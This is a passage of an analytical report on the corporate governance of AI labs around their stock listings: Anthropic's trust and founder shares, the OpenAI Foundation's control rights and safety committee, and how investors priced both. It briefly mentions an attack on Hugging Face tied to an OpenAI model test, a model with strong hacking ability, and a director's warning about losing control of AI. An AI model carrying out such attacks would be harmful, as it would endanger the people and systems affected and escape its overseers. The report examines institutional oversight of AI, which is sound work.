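Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating and corporate governance committee, a seat she can hold under the exemption for controlled companies. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust elects a majority of the board, not because of the founders' 50.1%. Her committee seat adds little to the founders' power over the three directors elected by shareholders, because Class F votes already decide those elections. It may matter more for the board's other committees, including the safety committee, because nominating committees usually recommend their members. Only independent directors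 sit on the audit and pay committees.

The trustees' independence isn't certain either, though they hold no Anthropic shares and Anthropic calls the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI. When Bernanke joined, his fellow trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar became an Anthropic executive in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic appoints Mariano Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief*. He was right to leave the trust, since he couldn't have done both jobs properly. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason not to upset its founders.

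His departure left three trustees until Stubbs joined on 21 October, five days before Anthropic published its S-1. If trustees decide by majority vote, two of them could have chosen most of the board of a company worth about a trillion dollars. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the IPO to put increasing pressure on the company's governance.

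### Do the founders answer to anyone?

Anthropic cites its founders' record to justify giving them so much power, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In the filing, it says it chose not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, to save computing power for research and safety. It also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. The seven founders have stayed together for five years, and they share control equally, so none of them can use the Class F share alone. They have pledged 80% of their Anthropic stock to charity.

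The Straits Times cites Meta as a warning. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety, after its leaders had spent years resisting shareholders who raised such issues at annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted more caution. A structure that protects founders from investors who want faster releases also protects them from investors who think the company is being reckless.

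The trust's directors can dismiss a founder of Anthropic from their job, and a founder whom the company removes for cause also loses their vote in Founder LLC. Critics who say the founders answer to no one are therefore overstating it. But the trust can do little about the founders as a group. The board would have to remove five of the seven for cause to start winding down the Class F share this way, and even that might fail if successors took their places. Long before then, the founders could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

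Some critics don't trust the founders' record. On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement called "MisAnthropic". In it, the center accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win trust while backing away from earlier commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The signatories include Oliver Hart, one of the two economists behind the idea of amoral drift, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Some signatories want AI to advance faster and others want it to slow down, so a shared view about the right pace can't explain the criticism.

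Their best evidence is that Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, removing a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board, so they could not have blocked the change alone. But earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust before changing it, so the trustees probably knew about the plan. The training delay Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 suggests it will sometimes pause anyway. But the founders can still decide otherwise next time, and shareholders who disagree can do little except sell.

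## How would OpenAI's foundation keep control of a listed company?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company, and selling shares to the public would not by itself change that. The weakness in this arrangement is that the foundation's directors are supposed to restrain the company, but nearly all of them also sit on its board.

### The structure set up in October 2025

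OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. In December 2024 it proposed that a for-profit company run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control and own a significant share of the company.

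The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years.

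The foundation's control comes from a class of shares, called Class N, that nobody else holds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, describes the rights these shares carry. As long as the foundation keeps the shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or, with some exceptions, issue other shares that carry a vote on directors. These rights don't depend on how much of the company the foundation owns.

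Other shareholders can remove directors too. The company's charter lets shareholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan. The board appears to have nine members, so shareholders could dismiss three a year. They could use this power against directors who put safety first, but the foundation would choose the replacements.

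### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI made 20 commitments, and in return the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring. The California agreement has no end date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent, so it would still bind OpenAI after an IPO. The table shows the commitments that matter most for a listing.

| Commitment | Has OpenAI met it? | Would it survive an IPO? |
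|---|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors | Yes | Yes, while the foundation keeps its Class N shares |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | It is in the charter, but critics doubt the practice | Yes, unless the foundation agrees to change the charter |
| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Yes, and it has delayed models | Probably, but the contract behind it is not public |
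| Two foundation directors stay off the company's board | Yes, since September 2026, with some doubt about California's wording | Yes |
| California gets 21 days' notice of major changes to control | No known change had required notice by September 2026 | Yes |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | The first report was due in late October 2026 | Yes |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it (Fortune, 2026). The charter's mission-only rule partly addresses his concern, because it names safety and security directly. But somebody has to decide which decisions the rule covers, and Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in its September update that OpenAI had not published its interpretation. The rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying,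 for example, although a lab that weakens a safety law may do more harm than one that releases a model too early.

Not For Private Gain also questions whether OpenAI consistently follows its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The framework was supposed to set out safeguards for models with critical capabilities before OpenAI built any. OpenAI began updating it only after deciding, in the summer of 2026, that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It did pause some of Astra's training in the meantime.

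#### The Safety and Security Committee

This committee belongs to the foundation and can require the company to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The foundation and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives the directors' papers but has no vote.

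Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had delayed others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than the written rule alone, because delays cost money, but the public doesn't know which models he meant or how long they waited. His testimony could be true even if the committee had only held up minor models for a couple of days.

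The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation could apparently get them help at any time, because the California agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs. The foundation's board makes the final decision on what those are.

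The committee could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face by halting a release, because the attack happened during testing. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but it can act only on what it knows. On 27 June, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not tell whether anyone had told the committee about this or earlier warnings. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of its investigation.

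#### Separate directors and notice

OpenAI had a year to find a second foundation director who, like Kolter, would stay off the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano about seven weeks before the deadline, and he also joined the safety committee, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment satisfies the condition described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), that the foundation must have at least two such directors. California's agreement is less clear, because it refers to a "current" director of the foundation. Read literally, that could mean somebody who was already a director in 2025 had to leave the company's board. OpenAI's own account of the structure also referred to a director who would "transition", but everybody who sat on both boards stayed on both.

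In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices.

The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state. An ordinary sale of shares isn't on this list, so OpenAI could apparently go public without triggering the 21-day rule if it left the Class N rights alone. Delaware also expects advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Notice gives the two states time to go to court, a right they reserved according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, but it doesn't give either a veto.

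### Can the same people serve both boards?

With Christiano, the foundation appears to have 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. If the foundation decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need four of those nine to side with them in a dispute with the company. To dismiss the company's board, those four would have to vote to remove themselves. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also has a vote on the foundation's board.

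OpenAI says it gave the two boards the same members to "avoid fragmented governance". This reason has some merit, because foundation directors who never attended the company's meetings would depend on executives for information. But Kolter gets that information as an observer. More of the foundation's directors could become observers too, which would give OpenAI most of the benefit without putting the same people on both boards.

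Directors who sit on both boards have the same duty to the mission on each, so the overlap creates less legal conflict over safety than it might seem to. Their duties differ more over money. In an IPO, for example, the company might accept a low price to make sure its shares sell, while the foundation would lose value if new investors paid too little. The company and the foundation can also disagree about which of them should pay for charitable work. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain observed that Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft seemed to be contributing company money to the same project. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid, the foundation spent charitable funds on an expense that shareholders would have borne.

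Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince run banks that are OpenAI customers. Adam D'Angelo, who sits on the safety committee according to Inside Philanthropy, runs Quora, another customer. A customer may want the next model as much as a shareholder does. OpenAI promised California that independent directors would form a majority of the company's board and fill its audit, pay and nominations committees, even though Nasdaq's rules let a controlled company skip some of that. But the company's board decides whether a director's ties compromise their judgement.

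Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony has since provided some evidence that it has. The nonprofit's dismissal of Altman in 2023 also weakens Weissman's reasoning, but Altman's return within five days supports his conclusion that the nonprofit lacks real control.

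OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that the foundation keeps the mission at the centre and that no other AI company has stronger mission-focused governance. Taylor described the foundation more modestly in court. When a lawyer asked whether it had staff for safety research, he said that the company "ensures safety" and that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain raises the concern that OpenAI's leaders really see the foundation that way. Taylor was answering a narrow question about research, so his remark is only weak evidence of their view, but it is an odd way to describe a body that can veto model releases.

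### What an IPO would do to the foundation's stake

The foundation's share of the company has probably shrunk already. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain estimates that the foundation's stake fell from 26% to 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares. An IPO would reduce it again. If OpenAI sold another $60 billion of new shares at a $1 trillion valuation, the foundation's stake would fall to about 21%, though it would still be worth $223 billion.

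Dilution would not reduce the foundation's right to appoint directors, because that right belongs to the Class N shares. It matters more when shareholders vote to remove directors. If each ordinary share has one vote and the charter requires two thirds of all votes, the foundation would need more than a third to block a removal alone, which it has never had. With a 26% stake, it would lose only if about 90% of the other votes went against it. With 21%, that figure falls to 84%. Microsoft's votes would then be decisive, because if it has kept its shares, no removal could reach two thirds with both Microsoft and the foundation opposed.

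Listing would also make it easier for the foundation to sell shares to fund its charitable work, but each sale would leave it with fewer votes to defend the directors it had chosen.

The foundation's wealth may also make it less willing to delay a model. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, the foundation would lose about $22 billion on paper in this example. Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant's 15-year deadline also rewards speed. The charter requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests, including the foundation's, on safety matters. That will be hard for directors who have also promised billions of dollars to medical research.

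### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and contributed $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. He wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. Ruwitch (2026) of NPR reported that OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay the foundation up to $150 billion. A listing would have been very difficult while a judge was considering whether to dismantle the company.

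On 18 May 2026 the jury found, after deliberating for about two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains. OpenAI announced its draft S-1 three weeks later.

The jury never decided whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge suggested he would struggle on appeal, because the deadline was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. If he won the appeal, he would probably get a new trial rather than an immediate order to break up the company.

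The attorneys general could affect the foundation's control more directly, because they can sue over the 2025 commitments. California's November suit over the Hugging Face attack makes that threat more credible, although a court could decide a case about inadequate safeguards without ruling on who controls the company.

### How OpenAI compares with Anthropic

OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's whole board, while Anthropic's trust elects four of seven directors and the founders can choose the rest. The foundation therefore has more formal power. But Anthropic's trustees don't sit on the company's board, so they can replace its directors without removing themselves.

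**Who can take that power away?** At Anthropic, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI, the foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares, and outsiders can't force it to. But the nine directors who also sit on the company's board could vote to give them up even if the other two objected. They would probably have to give California 21 days' notice first, since this would presumably count as a change of control.

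Outside authorities can clearly do more to enforce OpenAI's mission than Anthropic's. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, and can act if the foundation's directors neglect them. California can enforce its agreement with OpenAI in a San Francisco court. Anthropic has no charity above it and no such agreement, so enforcing its mission in court is mostly up to shareholders who own enough stock to sue.

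### What only the S-1 can settle

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet know whether the IPO will change the foundation's powers. Companies usually adopt a new charter when they list, and the S-1 must include it. The charter will show whether the Class N shares keep all their rights and whether public shareholders can vote directors out. The S-1 should also give the foundation's current stake, the terms of the warrant, the number of new shares for sale and the names of the directors OpenAI considers independent.

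It is harder to predict whether the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right will become public. OpenAI would have to file it with the S-1 if it counts as a material contract, and investors would then learn which decisions need the committee's consent and whether the company can end the arrangement. The committee's authority also rests on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. That resolution could stay private even after the listing, because it belongs to the foundation and not to the company selling shares.

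## How do investors read a lab's directors and control structure?

Investors tried to buy about seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, even though the shares give them little say over the company. Some large pension funds object to such arrangements in principle, but most of the evidence suggests that buyers tolerated the structure to get the shares. It is hard to tell from the share price what investors think of the directors or the voting rules, because the price has swung widely while both stayed the same.

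### Do prestigious directors raise a company's price?

In *Influencing Initial Public Offering Investors with Prestige*, Certo (2003) argued that a prestigious board might raise a company's IPO price. Investors have little record to judge a young company on, so they look at who is willing to be associated with it. A well-known director makes the company look more legitimate, which should make investors willing to pay more. The article is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether the effect exists or how large it is.

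In *How much prestige is enough?*, Pollock, Chen and colleagues (2010) studied 257 software IPOs and found that each additional prestigious executive or director raised a company's valuation by about as much as the last. Prestigious venture capital firms and underwriters also raised valuations, but additional ones did not keep adding value in the same way. This is because another experienced director can bring new contacts and advice, whereas a second famous bank mostly repeats the first one's endorsement.

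The theory is about young, unproven companies, and investors don't need a bank chief's name to take OpenAI seriously. If the theory did apply to AI labs, adding David Vélez and Robin Vince would have raised OpenAI's value even though its board already had several well-known members.

Good companies also attract good directors, which makes it hard to measure how much directors add to a company's value. Suppose a strong company is worth $1 billion, a weak one is worth $600 million, and directors add nothing to either. If famous directors choose the strong company, a simple comparison will suggest they add $400 million. A comparison can also understate what directors add. Chen, Hambrick and Pollock found that software companies short of prestige hired aggressively before their IPOs, so some famous people end up at weaker companies.

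Field and Lowry (2020), in *Bucking the Trend*, cite their earlier work, which concluded that "busy" boards, whose directors sit on several boards, add value in the years just after an IPO but not at mature companies. Only 12% of the founders and chief executives in the Stanford survey thought any of this affected the price. They may be wrong, since they don't see how each fund decides what to pay, but they also have the most reason to notice if a famous director brought in buyers.

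#### OpenAI's appointments and the betting odds

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, can also show how outsiders interpret an appointment. After Vélez and Vince joined OpenAI's board in July 2026, traders put the chance of a listing that year at 18.5%. Judging how much the appointments mattered requires comparing that figure with the odds just before the news.

The appointments could have had only a limited effect. If traders had raised the odds by the ratio of 1.6 from Venugopal and Yerramilli's data, they would have started from about 12%, and the appointments would have added six or seven percentage points. The real effect was probably smaller, because traders already knew about the draft S-1.

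The bet was only about 2026, so the reporters who saw the appointments as a sign of a coming IPO could still be right despite the low odds.

### How unequal votes affect what investors will pay

Most established companies give each share one vote, but a growing proportion of newly listed ones don't. Field and Lowry studied 5,980 companies that listed in the US between 1988 and 2017. Fewer than 10% of newly listed companies had share classes with unequal votes before 2000, compared with more than 25% in 2017. Among the 1,500 large and medium-sized companies in a leading US index, the proportion fell from 12% in the 1990s to 7%.

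The rise has two main explanations. Founders may need protection while they work on long projects that outsiders can't easily judge, so unequal votes could be good for all shareholders. Or founders may want to keep their jobs and privileges even if that harms everyone else. Field and Lowry concluded that they couldn't use share prices to tell which explanation is right, because companies choose their voting rules for reasons that also affect their value. For example, a founder whose company many investors want to own can demand more control than one who struggles to find buyers, so founder control could go together with high valuations even if it did harm.

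They looked instead at how mutual funds vote on directors, since the funds own the shares and must report their votes to the SEC. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote, recommended against 22% of directors at companies that had been public for five years or less, compared with 6% at mature ones. It generally opposes directors of new companies that have shares with unequal votes or staggered boards, where only some of the directors face election each year. Mutual funds were 72% less likely than ISS to oppose directors of new companies with staggered boards. The funds most likely to do their own research supported these directors as often as any others.

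The same careful funds, however, gave significantly less support when insiders' share of the votes far exceeded their share of the profits. Field and Lowry conclude that such wide gaps probably serve the insiders. They also cite studies suggesting that unequal voting rights can add value just after an IPO but not once a company has matured.

Anthropic's seven founders together have about 61% of the votes on general matters but about 22% of the Class A stock. The gap between their voting power and their economic stake is larger than those 39 percentage points, because Google, Amazon and other partners hold Class N shares with the same claim on profits. For comparison, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta and casts about 61% of the votes, according to an opinion column in The Business Times. All ten shareholder proposals at Meta failed in May 2026.

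The comparison with Meta isn't exact, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. But the trust may not reassure investors who dislike founder control, since it isn't accountable to them either. The column adds that even after the founders' share has gone, investors would need 85% of all Class A shares to take back the trust's seats.

### What analysts made of Anthropic's governance

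A week after Anthropic submitted its draft S-1, Rolfes (2026) scored five AI companies in *Anthropic*, a report for the data company PitchBook. Governance made up 20% of the score, and the rest covered revenue, use of capital, computing supply and lasting advantages over competitors. Anthropic got 8.2 out of 10 overall and 8.0 for governance. OpenAI got 4.8 overall, and xAI, counted as part of SpaceX, got 5.0.

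PitchBook preferred Anthropic's single company to OpenAI's several entities, but thought the S-1 could move Anthropic's governance score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. It didn't yet know whether the founders would control the votes or whether the trust would keep its status. Because the score depended on legal structure, recruiting experienced directors such as Chris Liddell would have done little to change it. Even the lowest governance score in that range would have cut Anthropic's total only to 7.7, still far above OpenAI's.

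The report also listed developments that would make PitchBook recommend holding less of the stock. The S-1 later confirmed one of them, a share structure that concentrated voting control with the founders. Yet PitchBook raised its estimate of Anthropic's value, which in June had a central range of $550 billion to $875 billion. By the first day of trading, its estimate was $79 a share, or $1.42 trillion counting stock options and similar awards, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's revenue had grown greatly in the meantime, which probably affected the estimate far more than the founders' voting control did.

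Aswath Damodaran, a New York University finance professor known for his public valuations of companies, was harsher about Anthropic's structure. He said it was "designed in hell for shareholders", according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. He cut his initial valuation of $1.475 trillion by roughly $100 billion because of higher computing costs and a greater regulatory burden, not governance. After he updated the number of shares, his estimate came to $77 a share. He was still willing to consider buying at a discount.

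NDTV's *Ahead Of IPO, Top Valuation Guru Says Anthropic's Share Voting Structure Would 'Put Kim Jong Un To Shame'* quotes Damodaran as calling the structure a "value discounter" that might not be a deal breaker. Many investors seem to have treated it that way. They would pay less for a company with such rules than for the same company without them, but no version without them was available to buy.

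### Objections from pension funds

Pension funds objected more formally, mostly to SpaceX. In May 2026 the heads of three of the largest US public pension systems wrote to Elon Musk about his planned control of the company. CNA's *Exclusive-New York, California pension leaders oppose 'extreme' SpaceX control structure* reports that they called the structure the most management-friendly ever brought to US markets at that scale. Under it, Musk could block his own removal as chief executive, and shareholders would have to take securities claims to private arbitration. SpaceX had also moved its legal home to Texas, where a company can require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they sue on its behalf. At the expected valuation of $1.75 trillion, a 3% stake would cost about $52 billion.

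Thirteen officials and fund managers, most of them state financial officers, pressed SpaceX to strengthen its governance, according to 977 The Bay's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers*. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large investors, asked for a meeting. Grice (2026) reported in *'Novel and extreme'* that analysts were also alarmed days before the IPO. SpaceX still listed with Musk in control and raised $75 billion.

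The Anthropic founders' Class F share plainly conflicts with CII's general policy. In *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* (2025), CII repeats that each share should have one vote, and extends its opposition to other devices that separate votes from ownership. Bolger's *CII Updates Reincorporation & Shareholder Voting Rights Policies* (2025) lists "golden shares", which let the holder block certain decisions, as an example. The policy is only a recommendation, though, and CII's members can buy what they like.

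New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, one of the three pension officials who had written to Musk, also wrote to Anthropic in October. This time he asked the company to pause its IPO until it had dealt with his concerns about safety and security, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Goldman Sachs to postpone the offering.

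Levine made these requests because he wanted Anthropic to be more cautious, which doesn't fit the usual picture of careful founders and greedy shareholders. If more shareholders thought like him, giving them votes might strengthen the company's safety commitments. But a pension fund has more reason than most investors to take this view, because it owns a little of almost every company and would suffer if one of them damaged the whole economy.

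Levine's office also explained that, despite his objections, New York City's pension funds would automatically buy Anthropic once it joined the Russell 3000, an index of US shares that they track. The funds already had about $7 million of their $330 billion exposed to the company. The pension systems that criticised SpaceX were in the same position.

### How the shares were priced and traded

Demand for Anthropic's shares let it set its price at $83, above its range of $70 to $78. Investors ordered seven times the number of shares for sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic shares slip 5% after record $107.3 billion IPO*, though a PitchBook analyst put it at about six times. Both figures overstate how many shares investors wanted, since buyers who expect to receive only part of an order often ask for more. The shares on offer were also only about 6% of the company, so even modest interest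 from large funds would have exceeded the supply.

The shares rose as much as 39% above the offer price on the first day and closed 17% above it. They then fell on each of the next three trading days. They first closed below $83 on 24 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. The next day they briefly fell to $73.85. The German site Aktiencheck covered their subsequent recovery in *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

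| Date | Closing price | Change | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17% on the offer price | The Nasdaq Composite index fell about 2.2% |
| 20 November | Just under $89 | −8.5% to −8.8%, depending on the report | Other technology stocks fell too |
| 23 November | About $88 | Slight fall | Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang and the Nasdaq jumped |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | The Nasdaq fell 1.5% |
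| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Anthropic delayed training its next model; the Nasdaq rose 1.45% |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% | Anthropic's encryption research drew attention to its models' abilities |
| 4 December | $126.00 | +4.1% | A report that OpenAI had missed a revenue target hurt most AI stocks |

Some of the early fall had to do with how the IPO was run. Investors complained that existing backers had received too many of the shares. The underwriters also had an option to take extra stock, which can help them support the price if it drops. By the second morning they had used all of it, buying another 147 million shares and raising the total to about $93.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Fall 8.77 Percent A Day After Nasdaq Stock Debut*. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that three brokers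 kept their positive view of the company when its shares fell below $83.

SpaceX had a similar first day, rising about 19% from $1.77 trillion at its IPO price of $135 a share to $2.1 trillion at the close, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Its shares fell below the offer price after 22 trading days, while Anthropic's did so on the fourth. By Anthropic's debut, SpaceX had recovered to around $1.95 trillion.

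Timing is a simpler explanation for these prices than governance. SpaceX listed in June, and Anthropic in a November when AI stocks were falling. The two companies are also in different businesses. If the prices did reflect investors' views on governance, they would mean that investors slightly preferred SpaceX, where one man has control and shareholders can't bring class actions. That is hard to believe after what the pension funds wrote.

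### What can these prices show about governance?

A share price could include a discount for weak shareholder rights, but nobody can observe what Anthropic would have been worth with ordinary voting rules. A 5% discount, for example, would be about $75 billion at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, but the share price moved by more than 5% on at least six of its first eleven trading days. It rose by 74% between the low of 25 November and the high of 4 December, while the founders' votes and the trust's powers stayed the same.

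Subtracting the market's movement doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic rose on a day when the Nasdaq fell, but the economist Mohamed El-Erian thought investors had sold other stocks to buy Anthropic's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. If so, the IPO helped cause the fall. Anthropic's revenue also grew 47% between the second and third quarters while its computing costs rose 78%, so two careful investors could easily disagree about its value by hundreds of billions of dollars without considering the board.

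A better test would compare the prices of two share classes in the same company that differ only in voting rights. Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares are such a pair, but Class N doesn't trade, so it has no market price.

The next best evidence is how the share price moves on news that bears on the mission. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also said the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The shares were up about 7% soon after the market opened. They closed up 15.9%, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

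The delay does not explain all of this. On the same day, the index compiler MSCI added Anthropic to its main global stock indexes, which obliges some funds to buy the shares. A broker predicted strong revenue growth. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) also pointed to bargain hunters, since the shares had been below the offer price the week before. Some buyers may have taken the encryption news as a sign that Anthropic's models were more advanced than they had thought, which would have nothing to do with safety.

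Even so, investors probably thought the delay cost Anthropic little or nothing. If they had thought it made the company 10% less valuable, the other news would have had to add nearly 30% to produce the same closing price, which seems unlikely. This is mildly encouraging for people who fear that a listed lab can't slow down. But customers could keep buying Anthropic's existing models, and the company had lost only six weeks. Investors might react very differently if it withheld a finished model for a year while OpenAI sold a similar one.

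### Approval or tolerance?

Investors who order shares in a lab's IPO may think its control structure makes the shares worth more, or at least no less, or they may prefer different rules but buy anyway. An oversubscribed IPO therefore doesn't show whether investors approve of the structure or only tolerate it.

Investors have some reasons to approve of the control structure. The mostly critical Business Times column acknowledges that founder control lets Amodei refuse the Pentagon's demands. Some investors may also believe that a lab with a reputation for caution will win more business customers, keep its best researchers and avoid an accident that could ruin it. Anthropic encourages this view by presenting safety and capability as reinforcing each other. But according to The Straits Times, the company warns in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of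 Class A shares.

The evidence that investors tolerate these control structures is stronger. Damodaran condemned the structure but remained open to buying at the right price. Public pension systems objected to Musk's control of SpaceX while expecting to own the shares through their index funds. Funds that track the Nasdaq-100 will also have to buy Anthropic. It joins the index on 21 December, and JPMorgan expects those funds to buy more than $12 billion of its stock, according to Aktiencheck. Those purchases will add to demand but won't reflect any judgment of the trust or the directors.

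Other buyers had business reasons to invest. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker AMD bought some of the $26 billion in stock that Anthropic sold privately at the IPO price. All four sell chips or computing services of the kind Anthropic needs, so they may have wanted to secure a large customer whatever they thought of its voting rules.

Investors treated Anthropic's warnings about AI in much the same way. Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?* asks why the market would value a company at $1.61 trillion when it says its technology could threaten humanity. It argues that such statements cost a company nothing at an IPO, so investors treat them as corporate philosophy, like Google's 2004 promise not to be evil. If that is right, many shareholders have accepted Anthropic's mission without expecting it to cost them much, and may object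 when it does.

Votes at Anthropic's first annual meeting will be better evidence than the share price of what investors think of its directors and control structure. If ISS follows its usual practice, it will recommend voting against some directors. Mutual funds will then have to vote on the seats open to Class A holders and report how they voted. Because the founders can outvote them, opposing a director won't change the result or put the investment at risk. A fund that dislikes the structure will therefore have little reason to hide it.
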